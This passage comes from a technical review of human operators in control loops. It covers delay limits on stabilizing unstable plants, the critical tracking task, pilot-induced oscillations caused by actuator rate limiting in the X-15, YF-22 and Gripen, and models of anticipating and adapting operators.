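3. Find the crossover frequency at which the loop would just oscillate if the delay were τ₀. People work near that frequency. The phase margin comes from the reduction in delay, and is about 0.08 ω_i ω_c radians.
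4. If the plant's gain changes, assume that the person changes theirs to compensate once they have adjusted, so that ω_c stays where it was.

With ω_i = 2.5 and the fitted ω_c, the third rule predicts margins of 54 degrees for the rate plant and 37 degrees for the acceleration plant. The fitted delays above give margins of 41 and 29 degrees, so the rule puts the plants in the right order but overestimates the margins by 13 and 8 degrees.

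The same rule implies that the phase margin shrinks to zero as the target slows down. McRuer and Krendel infer this partly from signals that keep circulating in the loop when there is no target, which they take to mean that the margin averages zero. But the remnant would keep signals circulating even if the margin were large.

The rules are most useful for testing whether a design is feasible. If a proposed plant needs so much anticipation that the added delay leaves no gain with a reasonable margin, the designer knows before anyone flies it that pilots will struggle. McRuer and Krendel leave responses to the error's acceleration out of the precision model for a related reason. People can produce these responses, but doing so adds more than half a second of delay and is so hard that nobody keeps it up for long.

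### Plants that run away

With the rate plant, an operator who has a long delay can always buy stability by working slowly. An unstable plant removes that option. Take

dx/dt = λx + u, or G = 1/(s − λ).

Without control, x grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 1/λ seconds, a period engineers call the divergence time constant. Let the agent act as a gain K with a delay τ, so that H = Ke^(−τs).

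At frequency ω this plant lags by 180 degrees minus arctan(ω/λ), and the delay adds ωτ. The phase margin at crossover is therefore

arctan(ω_c/λ) − ω_cτ.

For positive x, arctan(x) is always less than x, so the first term is less than ω_c/λ. The margin can be positive only if ω_c/λ exceeds ω_cτ, which means

λτ < 1.

If λτ is below 1, some crossover frequency gives a positive margin, because arctan(x) ≈ x for small x. For this plant, a positive margin is enough for stability. The gain at crossover is K = √(λ² + ω_c²), which always exceeds λ, as it must for the agent's push to overcome the divergence.

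The agent's delay must therefore be shorter than the divergence time constant. The loop becomes fragile well before the delay reaches that limit. In the next table, which follows from the same formulas, the middle column is the largest phase margin that any gain can give, and the last column is the ratio of the highest stabilizing gain to the lowest.

| λτ | Largest phase margin | Highest gain ÷ lowest gain |
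|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54° | 15 |
| 0.25 | 35° | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 16° | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 5° | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1° | 1.2 |

With the unstable plant 1/(s − 2), the loop is unstable if the pilot's gain is too low as well as if it is too high. This may be why the pilot's delay fell with this plant, since a shorter delay allows a larger phase margin. The best possible phase margin is 32 degrees with a delay of 0.14 seconds and 48 degrees with a delay of 0.07 seconds.

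### The critical tracking task

If delay limits a person's control of an unstable plant, the most unstable plant they can stabilize should indicate their delay. Jex, McDonnell and Phatak (1966), in *A "Critical" Tracking Task for Manual Control Research*, turned this into a test. The operator stabilizes a first-order unstable plant while the apparatus steadily increases its instability, λ, until the operator loses control. The score, called the critical instability, is the value of λ at that moment. From control theory and describing functions measured during the task, they concluded that the score depends mainly on the operator's effective delay.

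The task needs no moving target because the operator's own unsteadiness disturbs the plant, which amplifies the disturbance. The plant is usually λ/(s − λ), so its gain rises with its instability. The lowest operator gain that stabilizes the loop is therefore 1 for any λ, and the operator doesn't have to respond more strongly just to keep the loop stable as λ increases during the trial.

Near the end of a trial, the ranges of stabilizing gains and usable crossover frequencies become very narrow, which is why the task constrains behaviour more tightly than ordinary tracking. This narrowing also explains why a person should lose control a little before λτ reaches 1. When λτ is 0.9, a 20 per cent change in a person's gain takes it outside the stable range, and the remnant measurements suggest that people's gains do vary.

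Allen, Hogue and Parseghian, in *Control of Unstable Systems*, reviewed three decades of experiments on such plants. They put the limit for well-practised people at a divergence time constant of about 0.15 seconds with a stiff aircraft stick and 0.2 seconds with a car's steering wheel, or λ of about 6.7 and 5 per second. The 0.13-second delay that McRuer, Graham and colleagues fitted for 1/(s − 2) would put the limit at 7.7 per second, which is reasonably close. The 0.07-second delay from the matched traces would put it at 14 per second, so that delay is probably too short to use in a stability calculation.

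Allen and Jex ran a longer test of the relation in *Visual-Motor Response of Crewmen During a Simulated 90-Day Space Mission*. Four men spent 90 days sealed in a space station simulator and did the critical task three times a week, in trials of about a minute each. They had trained for five weeks before the mission, and their scores had levelled off within about 100 trials. In separate two-minute runs, at a fixed and easier instability, Allen and Jex measured the men's describing functions and extracted the delay.

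Scores correlated with 1/τ at 0.86. They were also steady, with a standard deviation of about 7 per cent of the mean after allowing for differences between men and between weeks. Confinement caused no significant decline on average, and most scores rose slowly with continued practice. All four men scored lower in the ninth week, when other investigators recorded low morale, more hostility and less sleep.

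The correlation may partly reflect a difference between two versions of the task rather than differences between people or days. The crew did both versions, the second with an extra integrator in the plant. To control that one, a person has to respond to the error's rate of change, which cancels the integrator but lengthens the delay and so lowers the critical instability. Allen and Jex's scatter plot shows both versions on one graph, and the correlation may pool them too. If it does, it still supports the relation between delay and stability, but it is weaker evidence that the score separates slow people from quick ones.

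In the same data, crossover frequency and phase margin both rose with 1/τ, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.93. People, or tasks, with longer delays therefore had slower loops and smaller phase margins. The operators slowed the loop when the delay was long, but not enough to keep the phase margin constant.

### A car with its rear wheels locked

These limits come from people who expected the change. Allen and colleagues put the limit at about 0.3 seconds for practised vehicle operators and about 0.5 seconds for inexperienced ones. They add that even these figures are too optimistic when the change surprises the operator.

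Their example is hard braking in a car whose rear wheels lock first. A sliding wheel produces no sideways force, so nothing holds the back of the car in line, and the car begins to spin. For a typical front-wheel-drive car, they calculate a divergence time constant of 0.27 seconds at 40 miles an hour and 0.24 seconds at 60. Both are shorter than their limit for practised operators and about half their limit for inexperienced ones.

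In the model of driver and car, a driver who keeps normal steering habits has an unstable loop at every level of visual gain. To stabilize the loop, the driver has to respond differently to the feeling of rotation, stop making slow trimming corrections, and look further down the road. Even then, the stability margin is very small. It helps that the car becomes less unstable as it slows, and that the driver only has to keep control until it stops.

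Surprise adds another delay before any of this begins. In laboratory experiments, people took between half a second and three seconds to notice a sudden change in the plant. At 40 miles an hour, the deviation can grow more than sixfold in half a second.

A simple calculation shows what this does to the region of attraction. Suppose that the agent's command cannot exceed M in either direction. In the plant dx/dt = λx + u, the strongest correction brings x back only if x is still smaller than M/λ. An agent that first reacts after T seconds can therefore recover only from disturbances smaller than

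(M/λ)e^(−λT).

With λ = 3.7 and T = 0.5, the delay before the agent responds reduces the largest recoverable disturbance to about a sixth of its value without the delay. Phase margins do not reflect this reduction because they are calculated on the assumption that the command can be as large as necessary and that the agent is already responding.

Allen and colleagues also tested ordinary drivers on a closed course. The drivers approached at about 40 miles an hour and had to stop within 180 feet, inside a 12-foot lane. A valve changed the balance between the front and rear brakes from run to run. The drivers were told only that the test was about stopping and that the car's characteristics would vary. The car finished furthest out of line when the brakes were set most strongly towards locking the rear wheels, and straightest when the front wheels tended to lock first.

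### Could a better controller beat the limit?

The condition λτ < 1 is for an agent that responds only to the size of the error. One that also responds to its rate of change can do better. Let H = K(1 + T_L s)e^(−τs). The loop gain at very high frequencies is KT_L, and it has to stay below 1, because the delay makes the phase there run through every possible angle. Since K must still exceed λ, T_L has to be less than 1/λ. The phase margin is now

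arctan(ω_c/λ) + arctan(ω_cT_L) − ω_cτ,

and by the same argument as before it can be positive only if τ is less than 1/λ + T_L. The limit therefore moves from λτ = 1 to λτ = 2. For a person the gain would be smaller than this suggests, because anticipation itself lengthens the delay.

A machine could go further by using an exact model of the plant to predict the present state from old measurements. In principle, a linear controller that does this can stabilize the plant with any delay. But it has a drawback that no linear, time-invariant controller can avoid, and the proof is short.

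Let T = HG/(1 + HG) be the closed-loop ratio of output to target. The plant's transfer function is infinite at s = λ, so T equals exactly 1 there. Every signal that goes round the loop passes through the delay, so T = e^(−τs)F for some stable F, and at s = λ we have F = e^(λτ). A stable transfer function is never larger in the right half of the complex plane than its greatest value on the imaginary axis (this is the maximum modulus principle). On that axis the delay factor has size 1, so T and F are equally large. Hence

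max |T(jω)| ≥ e^(λτ).

At some frequency, the loop amplifies the target, or any noise in what the agent perceives, by at least this factor. The factor is 1.6 for λτ = 0.5, 2.7 for λτ = 1 and 7.4 for λτ = 2. It also limits how wrong the model of the plant may be, because a loop stays stable under every relative error of size δ in the plant only if δ times the peak of |T| is below 1. No linear controller can tolerate all relative errors of 37 per cent at λτ = 1, or of 14 per cent at λτ = 2.

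The bound holds regardless of what the controller is made of, so it applies to a pilot near a steady operating point, a circuit, and a language model whose response is approximately linear. If the language model takes two seconds to return a command, λτ = 1 corresponds to a plant whose deviations grow by a factor of e every two seconds. The proof does not cover controllers that change their control law during operation.

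### Where the crossover model ends

McRuer and Krendel took their crossover-model data from motivated, well-trained men who gave the task their full attention in comfortable surroundings, and they attribute the high ω_c and low τ to these conditions. A pilot who is tired or talking on the radio may take longer to respond, and an analysis that uses the laboratory delay will then overestimate the stability margin. A pilot who lets small errors pass has a lower effective gain, which is harmless with a rate plant but not with an unstable one.

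The model also assumes that the person sees only the error and cannot predict the target. A driver can see the road ahead and respond to it directly, which makes up for much of the reaction delay. But Mulder and colleagues note that people who are inexperienced or under stress may fall back on responding to the error alone, even if the display shows them more. The form of the crossover model may therefore fit better in an emergency than in routine driving, while the delay measured on a calm, practised subject fits worse.

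## Oscillations between pilot and aircraft

If a pilot reacts too strongly or too late, the pilot and aircraft can oscillate together, even if the aircraft is steady when flown hands-off. Engineers call this a pilot-induced oscillation. The US military standard for flying qualities defines it as an oscillation caused by the pilot's efforts to control the aircraft. Klyde (2022), in *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Control Surface Rate Limiting*, a doctoral thesis at Delft, considers this definition too broad because it would include the small wobbles of any student pilot's landing. His definition also requires that the stick and the aircraft's response be about half a cycle out of step, and that the oscillation be large enough to interfere with the task. If the aircraft keeps oscillating after the pilot stops trying to control it, the cause is poor damping in the aircraft.

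Many people dislike the name "pilot-induced oscillation" because "induced" sounds like blame. *Assessing Aircraft Susceptibility to Nonlinear Aircraft-Pilot Coupling/Pilot-Induced Oscillations* (Hess and Stout, 1997) uses two names in its title and defines the problem as an unwanted closed-loop coupling. Others write "pilot-in-the-loop oscillation", which keeps the initials. The objection is fair, since stability is a property of the whole loop, and a lag in the hydraulics reduces phase margin just as a lag in the pilot does. Klyde keeps the old name but describes dangerous cases without blaming anyone, saying that the oscillation drives the pilot, who has to abandon the original task to stop it.

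A committee of the US National Research Council, in the National Academies' *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997), sorted these oscillations by how far the loop departs from linear behaviour:

- In Category I the loop is essentially linear, and the cause is too much lag or gain. The crossover model covers these cases, and the pilot can usually end them by easing off.
- In Category II a control surface reaches the limit of its speed or travel. Otherwise the loop is close to linear.
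- In Category III the dynamics of the aircraft or the pilot change abruptly, for example when the flight control system switches modes. An analyst then needs at least two models, one for each side of the change.

Klyde reports that Category I dominates in flight research, while most severe oscillations belong to Category II. Category III is rare but always severe.

### What a rate limit does to a command

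A hydraulic actuator has a maximum speed at which it can move a control surface, and designers often set a stricter limit in software to protect the hardware. Let the limit be R degrees per second and the command A sin ωt. The command changes fastest as it passes through zero, at a rate of Aω. The surface can keep up until Aω exceeds R, after which it falls behind for part of each cycle. Once Aω exceeds about 1.86R, the surface always moves at full speed. It travels one way until it meets the command coming back, then reverses, tracing a triangular wave.

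Half a cycle lasts π/ω seconds, so the surface covers πR/ω degrees between one extreme and the other, and its peak is πR/(2ω). The sine wave at the command's own frequency has 8/π² of the triangle's height. Dividing its amplitude by A gives the gain:

gain = 4R / (πAω).

The surface peaks when it meets the falling command. If this happens at an angle φ after the command's own peak, then A cos φ = πR/(2ω), and the lag is

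φ = arccos(πR / (2Aω)).

Together these make up the describing function of a saturated rate limiter. The switch in the earlier section changed only the gain, but a rate limiter also delays the signal.

| Fastest command rate, Aω | Gain | Added lag |
|---|---|---|
| up to R | 1 | 0° |
| 1.86R | 0.68 | 32° |
| 2R | 0.64 | 38° |
| 3R | 0.42 | 58° |
| 4R | 0.32 | 67° |
| 10R | 0.13 | 81° |

The lag sets in abruptly. A command less than twice as fast as the surface can follow already reduces the phase margin by 32 degrees. Klyde notes that the formulas are exact for a limit in software, but they overstate the added lag for a real actuator, which has some lag of its own. In one of his examples, the formulas give 33 degrees, while a simulation gives 25.

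The height of the triangle, πR/(2ω), does not depend on A. If a pilot doubles the command from 2R to 4R, the surface therefore moves no further, but it reverses later, with 29 degrees more lag. To the pilot, the aircraft seems to have stopped responding, and the natural reaction is to move the stick even further.

### How a stable loop begins to oscillate

The slower loop from the previous section has a crossover frequency of 3 radians per second, a delay of 0.43 seconds and a phase margin of 16 degrees. If a rate limiter is placed between the pilot and the aircraft and the command reaches 2R, the limiter adds 38 degrees of lag. It also lowers the gain, which reduces the crossover frequency to 1.9 radians per second. At that frequency the pilot's delay adds 47 degrees of lag instead of 74, so about 5 degrees of margin remain. If the crossover frequency had stayed at 3 radians per second,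 the limiter's lag would have exceeded the margin by 22 degrees.

As commands get larger, the limiter's lag approaches 90 degrees. The rest of the loop adds another 90 degrees even without delay, so the pilot's reaction time can add almost no lag before the loop becomes unstable. The boundary between stability and instability is a limit cycle, so, as for the switch, the gain around the loop must be one and the total lag 180 degrees. These two conditions determine the amplitude A and the frequency ω. Here, ω = 1.2 radians per second and A = 2.7R (2.7 degrees for each degree per second of R), so Aω is about 3.2R.

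This limit cycle is the boundary between smaller oscillations, which die away, and larger ones, which grow. The linear loop would recover from a disturbance of any size, but the rate limiter makes its region of attraction finite.

This loop is simple enough to solve exactly. The surface moves at a constant rate between reversals, so the command follows parabolic arcs, and fitting them together gives a repeating motion in which the surface peaks at

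h = ω_c R τ² / [2(ω_cτ − 1)].

With the present numbers, h is 0.96R and the command peaks at 1.4R. The describing function gave 2.7R, so it puts the tipping point about twice as far away as it really is. The exact formula has no solution if ω_cτ is 1 or less, so only loops above that value are at risk. Between 1 and 1.57, the linear loop is stable, but a large enough disturbance makes it diverge. A phase margin below 33 degrees in this loop therefore protects only against small disturbances.

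### The first flight of the X-15

On 8 June 1959 Scott Crossfield flew the X-15 rocket plane for the first time, in an unpowered glide with the pitch damper off. Severe pitch oscillations developed as he raised the nose for landing. The horizontal stabilizer, which controls pitch on this aircraft, could move at most 15 degrees per second, and its recorded position traces a triangular wave. Klyde measures the oscillation frequency at about 3.3 radians per second.

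Linear analysis does not predict this. The aircraft passes all the linear criteria that Klyde applies. If the pilot responds in proportion to pitch angle, the linear loop becomes unstable only at a very high gain, and the frequency at which it does so, 5.31 radians per second, is far above the recorded one.

Elkind's subjects could predict a slow sine wave and follow it almost in step, and Klyde cites evidence that pilots can do this up to about 3 cycles per second. He therefore treats the pilot as a pure gain, with no delay, once an oscillation has become regular.

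The calculation is the same as for the simple loop, with the X-15's transfer function in place of the integrator. Ashkenas, Jex and McRuer had already used the technique in a 1964 report, and Klyde, McRuer and Myers (1995), in *Unified Pilot-Induced Oscillation Theory Volume I*, revived and extended it. For the X-15, Klyde and colleagues raised the pilot's gain until a limit cycle first became possible:

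| Method | Frequency (rad/s) |
|---|---|
| Recorded in flight | about 3.3 |
| Linear loop, pure-gain pilot | 5.31 |
| Rate limiter added, triangular-wave formula | 2.64 |
| Rate limiter added, actuator's own lag included | 2.69 |
| Rate limiter added, pilot with lead and a 0.25-second delay | 3.3 |

Adding the rate limiter changes the predicted frequency from 61 per cent too high to about 20 per cent too low. The last row agrees exactly because Klyde chose that pilot model to reproduce the recorded frequency, so the agreement is not a prediction. A different pure gain would not have removed the 20 per cent error. In the same equations, a higher gain lowers the frequency of the sustained oscillation, to about 2.1 radians per second when the gain is roughly doubled. Crossfield must have been doing more than responding in proportion to pitch angle, and some anticipation is a reasonable guess.

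The equations also give an amplitude. At 2.64 radians per second, a surface that always moves at 15 degrees per second swings about 9 degrees to either side. At the recorded frequency, it would swing about 7 degrees.

Nguyen, Lowenberg and Neild (2021), in *Effect of Actuator Saturation on Pilot-Induced Oscillation*, checked the X-15 result by a method that does not assume sine waves, using software that follows a repeating motion of the full equations as one parameter changes. On their scale, the linear loop becomes unstable at a pilot gain of 7.1. With the rate limit, a sustained oscillation already exists at a gain of 2.4, and the describing function gives about 2.3 for their version of the aircraft. Between 2.4 and 7.1, steady flight and the oscillation are both stable. In a simulation at a gain of 2.41, a small jolt to the elevator died away, but a larger one sent the aircraft into the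 oscillation.

The feedback loop has two limit cycles in this range of gains. A disturbance that pushes the aircraft past the smaller cycle grows until the aircraft settles into the larger one, which is a sustained oscillation. Raising the gain shrinks the smaller cycle toward steady flight and enlarges the larger one. At a gain of 7.1 the smaller cycle shrinks to zero, so any disturbance leads to the sustained oscillation.

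Reducing the gain helps only if the pilot reduces it far enough. When Nguyen and colleagues started with a high gain and lowered it slowly, the oscillation continued as the gain fell past 7.1 and stopped only below 2.4. They found a similar problem in a model of the Space Shuttle *Enterprise*, which oscillated on landing in 1977. With the longest time delay they considered, the same 15-degree stick movement could produce a response with a phase lag of either 22 or 177 degrees, depending on what had happened before. To return to the smaller lag, the pilot would have had to reduce the stick movement below 3.9 degrees while close to the ground.

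Doubling the actuator's rate limit R doubles every amplitude in the solution but leaves the gain of 2.4 and the frequency unchanged, because the describing function depends only on the ratio Aω/R. The aircraft then needs a larger disturbance to start oscillating, but the oscillation is also larger unless the control surface reaches the end of its travel.

### The YF-22, the Gripen and Flight 3838

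In 1992 the YF-22 prototype fighter went into a pitch oscillation at low altitude over Edwards Air Force Base in California and was heavily damaged when it came down. The test pilot, Thomas Morgenfeld, said afterwards he thought something had broken. In the traces that Klyde reproduces, pitch angle lags the stick by about 180 degrees at the start and by more at the end. A rate limiter would increase the lag in this way as commands grow, and it would also make a working aircraft feel broken. The limiter formula does not explain how the oscillation started.

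Saab's JAS 39 Gripen crashed in 1989 and again in 1993. The first crash happened on the aircraft's sixth flight, during a gusty approach, with a pilot who had not flown it before. Nguyen and colleagues point to simultaneous pitch and roll demands that overloaded the elevons (their paper misprints the year as 1999). The elevons control both pitch and roll, so a rapid roll command leaves less of R for pitch.

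The Gripen is also unstable without its flight control computer, which makes a rate limit much more dangerous. In the simple loop, the limiter partly helped by lowering the gain. But an unstable plant needs a minimum gain to stabilize it, and a saturated limiter can reduce the gain below that minimum. In the plant dx/dt = λx + δ, where the surface deflection δ starts at zero and changes no faster than R, no controller can recover once x exceeds R/λ², not even a perfect pilot with no delay.

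As a remedy, Saab changed the software so that the limited signal reverses almost as soon as the command does. In *Investigating the Role of Rate Limiting in Pilot-Induced Oscillations*, Klyde and Mitchell describe the change as a patch that reduces the harm without removing the limit. The change went into production aircraft after simulator and flight tests.

On 14 September 1999, Olympic Airways Flight 3838, a Falcon 900 business jet, was carrying a Greek government delegation to Bucharest. The system that makes the control column heavier at high speed had failed, leaving the column much too light. During the descent the autopilot disengaged, the crew took over by hand, and the aircraft pitched violently up and down. Seven people who were not wearing seat belts died.

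The light column can explain this without a rate limit, because a pull of normal strength moves the elevators too far and so raises the gain around the loop. Under the crossover model's fourth rule, pilots reduce their own gain to compensate, but only after they have adjusted. These pilots had been flying on autopilot and had no time to adjust. The event combines the excessive gain of Category I with the sudden change of Category III, and a stability margin calculated for the aircraft in normal condition would not have applied.

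### Duda's onset-point criterion

Holger Duda, of the German aerospace centre DLR, developed a test in the 1990s that a designer can apply before anyone flies the aircraft. It uses the point at which the limiter first becomes active:

1. Choose the amplitude of the pilot's stick movement. Duda recommends the maximum.
2. Find the lowest frequency at which that movement makes the surface reach its rate limit.
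3. Represent the pilot by a pure gain that leaves a phase margin between 20 and 60 degrees.
4. Cut the loop at the limiter, and read off the gain and phase of everything else at the frequency found in step 2.

Duda used data from fixed-wing aircraft to draw a boundary on a chart of gain against phase. If the point lies above the boundary, the aircraft is prone to oscillate. The reasoning is that the limiter adds lag just beyond the onset frequency, which can destabilize the loop if the loop gain there is high but does little harm if it is low.

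The criterion's test results are mixed, mainly because of the first step. Gilbreath (2001), in *Prediction of Pilot Induced Oscillations (PIO) Due To Activator Rate Limiting*, applied the criterion to three earlier flight-test programmes and then to four new configurations flown on a modified F-16. With the maximum stick movement, the criterion predicted oscillations in some cases where none occurred. With the movements the pilots had actually made, its predictions agreed well with the pilots' ratings. This supports the theory but is less useful to a designer, who does not have those movements until after the flight.

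Helicopter researchers had the same problem. Jones (2020), in *The use of the Open-Loop Onset Point (OLOP)*, replaced the maximum stick movement with the movement expected for each task, and used a more detailed pilot model. The predictions then reflected the pilots' assessments. Estimating the movement for each task is probably the best a designer can do, but an emergency may require a much larger one.

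The criterion can also miss a second point where saturation begins. Nguyen and colleagues applied it to the X-15 at a pilot gain of 1.5, where no sustained oscillation exists without outside forcing. The aircraft was clearly on the safe side of the boundary with a limit of 22.5 degrees per second, but the usual procedure put it almost on the boundary with the real limit of 15. Their own method found another onset point, at a slightly lower frequency and on the unsafe side, which the aircraft could reach after a large enough disturbance.

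### Same aircraft, different pilots

In a 1997 flight experiment by students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, the effect of a rate limit depended heavily on the aircraft. Klyde and Mitchell report that three pilots flew the NT-33A, a research jet whose computer could imitate other aircraft, with rate limits from 10 to 157 degrees per second. One simulated aircraft flew well without artificial stabilization, and no pilot reported an oscillation in it even at the lowest limit. Another had an unstable airframe and relied on feedback for the same good response, and every reduction in its rate limit produced at least one divergent oscillation.

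The two aircraft would have felt alike to a pilot who never reached the limit. Analysis can reveal the difference, which is a strong argument for doing it. In a later ground simulation, seven pilots flew the unstable aircraft with a limit of 20 degrees per second, and six lost control. The seventh flew it twice without reaching the limit. This pilot made the gentlest corrections of the group, as measured by the speed of the closed loop. Klyde and Mitchell point out that if this had been the manufacturer's chief test pilot, the company might have built the aircraft.

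The method can identify aircraft in which a sustained or divergent oscillation is possible, and the pilot gain at which it becomes possible. It cannot predict when a particular pilot will use that gain, or when a gust will be large enough to trigger the oscillation. Klyde and Mitchell conclude that rate limiting can cause the oscillation or result from it, and that severe limiting can also happen without any oscillation.

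Klyde also tried to detect these oscillations by continuously tracking the strength of the pilot's dominant stick movement and the aircraft's phase lag at the frequency of that movement. This measure agreed with the pilots' ratings in 23 of 26 flight-test cases. A control room could use it to warn a crew, but only after the stick and the aircraft had begun to move out of phase.

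## Operators who adapt, and machines that adapt with them

The limit cycles in the previous section came from pilot models with a fixed control law. These models don't describe operators who can see or guess where the target is going, or operators whose control law is changing because they are still learning or because the plant has just failed.

### From reacting to anticipating

In 1960 Krendel and McRuer divided manual skill into three stages, which Mulder and colleagues review. In the compensatory stage, the person responds only to the error. In the pursuit stage, they also respond directly to the target or to the plant's output. In the precognitive stage, they know the target so well that they can issue a learned series of commands without feedback for a while.

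The display does not determine which stage applies. People can anticipate a predictable target even when the display shows only the error, and if anticipating doesn't help them, they may keep reacting to the error even when the display shows more.

Anticipation affects accuracy and stability differently. Let r be the target, x the output and G the plant. The person adds a direct response F to the target, called feedforward, to the usual response H to the error:

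u = Fr + H(r − x), so x = r · (GF + GH) / (1 + GH).

If the operator's feedforward response F is the inverse of the controlled system G, the output equals the target whatever the feedback response H is. F does not appear in the denominator of the closed-loop transfer function, which determines stability. A person who anticipates well can therefore follow a fast target without raising the gain of the feedback loop, whereas a person who only reacts has to give up phase margin for accuracy.

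It also becomes easy to mismeasure the loop. Suppose F supplies 80 per cent of the ideal response and GH is a crossover-model loop with a crossover frequency of 3 radians per second and a delay of 0.2 seconds. At that frequency, GH has a gain of 1 and a lag of 124 degrees. In a compensatory task the ratio of output to error equals GH, but here it has a gain of 4.3 and a lag of 74 degrees, so a phase margin read from it would be meaningless. To separate F from H, the experimenter has to add an independent disturbance to the plant as well as moving the target. Mulder and colleagues say that until recently hardly anyone had done this.

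With preview, such as a view of the road ahead, a person can respond to the target's future position. Mulder and colleagues describe a model fitted to people who could see one second ahead. In the model, the person responds mainly to a point on the target typically 0.6 to 2 seconds in the future. The person smooths the target's motion at this far point, scales it by a factor between about 0.5 and 1.2, subtracts the plant's present output, and responds to the difference as if it were an ordinary error. A second, optional response to a nearer point, 0.1 to 0.9 seconds ahead, helps the person follow the target's fast components. With no preview, no smoothing and a factor of 1, the far response reduces to the compensatory model. With a factor of 0, the person ignores the target and only steadies the plant.

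The evidence for the precognitive stage is thinner. In one experiment, people tracked sums of two, three or four sine waves whose frequencies were either harmonically related or not. A linear model without prediction gives the same accuracy for both kinds. People did clearly better with the harmonic targets, and their estimated feedforward delay was close to zero, which is too short for a reaction. In another experiment, twelve people followed a target made of straight ramps with the plant 1/s. At low frequencies their feedforward came close to 1/G, and in four of them its phase implied they were ahead of the target. They all still needed and used feedback, because when a person works from memory alone, any error evolves according to the plant's dynamics and grows if the plant is unstable.

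### How much the exception covers

Mulder and colleagues use tasks like these to argue that established theory describes the exception in manual control rather than the rule. They compare their field with the study of vision in the 1950s, when experimenters made people look at static scenes from a fixed position. The psychologist James Gibson objected that people normally see while moving. Similarly, it is hard to think of an everyday control task in which a person sees only an unpredictable error.

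The complaint matters less for stability than for accuracy, because the feedback part of the preview model has the same form as the compensatory model, and only that part enters the denominator of the closed-loop transfer function. Its parameters may differ from those of the compensatory model, however, and the same person's parameters may differ between a simulator and an aircraft. When seven pilots did a roll-tracking task in both, their gain was lower in flight than in the simulator with full motion, for reasons that remain unclear.

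In a follow-up paper, *Manual Control with Pursuit Displays*, Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2019) describe two models that could lead to a universal one for pursuit tracking. However, they find that people adopt a huge variety of strategies once they see the target and the output separately. They also argue that any fixed linear model must eventually fail for skilled people, because they learn the statistics of the task and adapt their behaviour to them.

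### An optimal controller with human limits

Instead of listing adjustment rules, one can assume that a trained person does as well as a human body allows and calculate what that would look like. David Kleinman, Sheldon Baron and William Levison did this in *An Optimal Control Model of Human Response* (1970). Their model has five steps:

1. The person perceives the error and its rate of change about 0.2 seconds late, with random noise added. The noise power is proportional to the variance of the signal itself, typically with a ratio of 0.01.
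2. A Kalman filter, which weighs each observation against a prediction from an internal model of the plant, estimates the plant's state as it was 0.2 seconds ago.
3. The internal model and the commands already given carry this estimate forward to the present.
4. The person multiplies the predicted state by fixed gains. These minimize a weighted sum of the mean-square error and the mean-square speed of the stick.
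5. The penalty on stick speed acts like a muscle lag of about 0.1 seconds, and the muscles add some noise of their own.

The calculation gives the lead, lag and crossover frequency, so the analyst can use it for plants with several outputs and displays, for which no verbal rules exist.

Its account of instability is unusual. With an accurate internal model, prediction cancels the effect of the delay on stability, so without noise the loop would be stable for any delay. The limit comes from the noise. Take the unstable plant dx/dt = λx + u and a person who perceives only x. Let σ² be the variance of x and ρ the noise ratio, so that the noise has intensity πρσ². Even the best filter leaves an estimation variance of at least 2λ times that intensity, and carrying the estimate forward by τ seconds multiplies it by e^(2λτ). The variance of x cannot be smaller than the variance of this prediction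 error, so a finite σ² requires

2πρλe^(2λτ) < 1.

With ρ = 0.01 and τ = 0.2 seconds, λ must stay below about 3.7 per second. Allen and colleagues put the limit for practised people using a stiff stick at about 6.7 per second. The full model would come closer to that figure, because it assumes the person can also perceive the rate of change.

Mulder and colleagues object that the optimal control model has too many parameters for experiments to validate it. A stripped-down version, without delay or muscle lag, makes the problem visible. Let the plant be dx/dt = u plus a random disturbance. The cost weights determine a control gain ℓ, the noise determines a filter gain k, and the person's transfer function from error to command is

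H = ℓk / (s + ℓ + k).

Swapping ℓ and k does not change the describing function. A person who sees poorly and cares a lot about the error (ℓ = 6, k = 2) has the same one, 12/(s + 8), as a person who sees well and cares less (ℓ = 2, k = 6). In this example the remnant would distinguish the two, since its power differs by a factor of nine. But measured remnants vary fivefold, and in the full model muscle noise can account for part of any difference.

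The objection hardly matters for calculating the phase margin in the measured task, because both parameter sets give the same H. But if the disturbance grew, k would change and ℓ would not, and the two people would respond differently. The objection therefore matters when predicting behavior under new conditions, which is the main reason for using such a model.

### Hess's structural model

Ronald Hess took a different approach in *A Structural Model of the Adaptive Human Pilot* (1980), by modelling the signal paths in the body. The error passes through a gain K and a delay τ and becomes a command to the arm. The arm and stick, N, turn this into movement. Sensors in the muscles and joints report the movement back through a path F, and the nervous system subtracts that signal from the command. This inner loop gives

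H = Ke^(−τs) · N / (1 + NF).

Where NF is large, H is approximately Ke^(−τs)/F, so the person can produce lead or lag by changing how they use the feeling of their hand. If F is proportional to sG around the crossover frequency, HG becomes a constant times e^(−τs)/s, which is the crossover model. In that case, the person compares what they want with the rate at which the plant should respond to the hand movement they feel.

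For the plant 1/s², this requires F = K_F/s. With N as a second-order system of natural frequency ω_n and damping ratio ζ, the inner loop is itself stable only if

K_F < 2ζω_n.

Typical values of 10 radians per second and 0.7 put the limit at 14. The approximation H ≈ Ke^(−τs)/F holds only at frequencies well below K_F, so the arm limits how much anticipation a person can supply. The precision model has no such limit, because it treats lead as a free parameter. But F has to contain the plant's dynamics, so the model that uses F assumes that the person already knows them.

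### When the plant changes suddenly

Mulder and colleagues describe a compensatory task in which the plant changes from 90/[s(s + 6)], which behaves much like 1/s, to 30/[s(s + 0.2)], which behaves much like 1/s². If the delay is 0.25 seconds and the person keeps using a control law that gave the old plant a crossover frequency of 3 radians per second, the phase margin falls from 47 degrees to −9. Solving the closed-loop equation numerically gives an oscillation whose amplitude doubles about every 3.4 seconds.

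That leaves some time to adapt. *Adaptive Manual Control*, van Ham's 2021 master's thesis at Delft, reports that people in earlier experiments adapted fully within two to five seconds, depending on the change. In the example, the oscillation would grow by a factor of 1.5 to 2.8 in that time. The skidding car discussed earlier leaves far less time, because its deviations grow by a factor of e in about a quarter of a second.

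Researchers split those seconds into three phases, in which the person detects a change, identifies the new plant, and then modifies their control law. Most of the experiments concern detection. In an older algorithm by Phatak and Bekey, the person notices a change when the error and its rate cross fixed boundaries. Phatak and Bekey derived these boundaries from simulated failures in a vertical take-off aircraft. Van Ham tested them on six trained people, who pressed a button during a pitch-tracking task when they noticed that the plant had changed. Only 1 per cent of the presses fitted the algorithm.

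A relative threshold worked better. Simulated detections came close to realistic ones when the threshold was about four times the standard deviation of the error and error rate before the change. Van Ham chose this multiple using data from the same experiment, so it needed a separate test.

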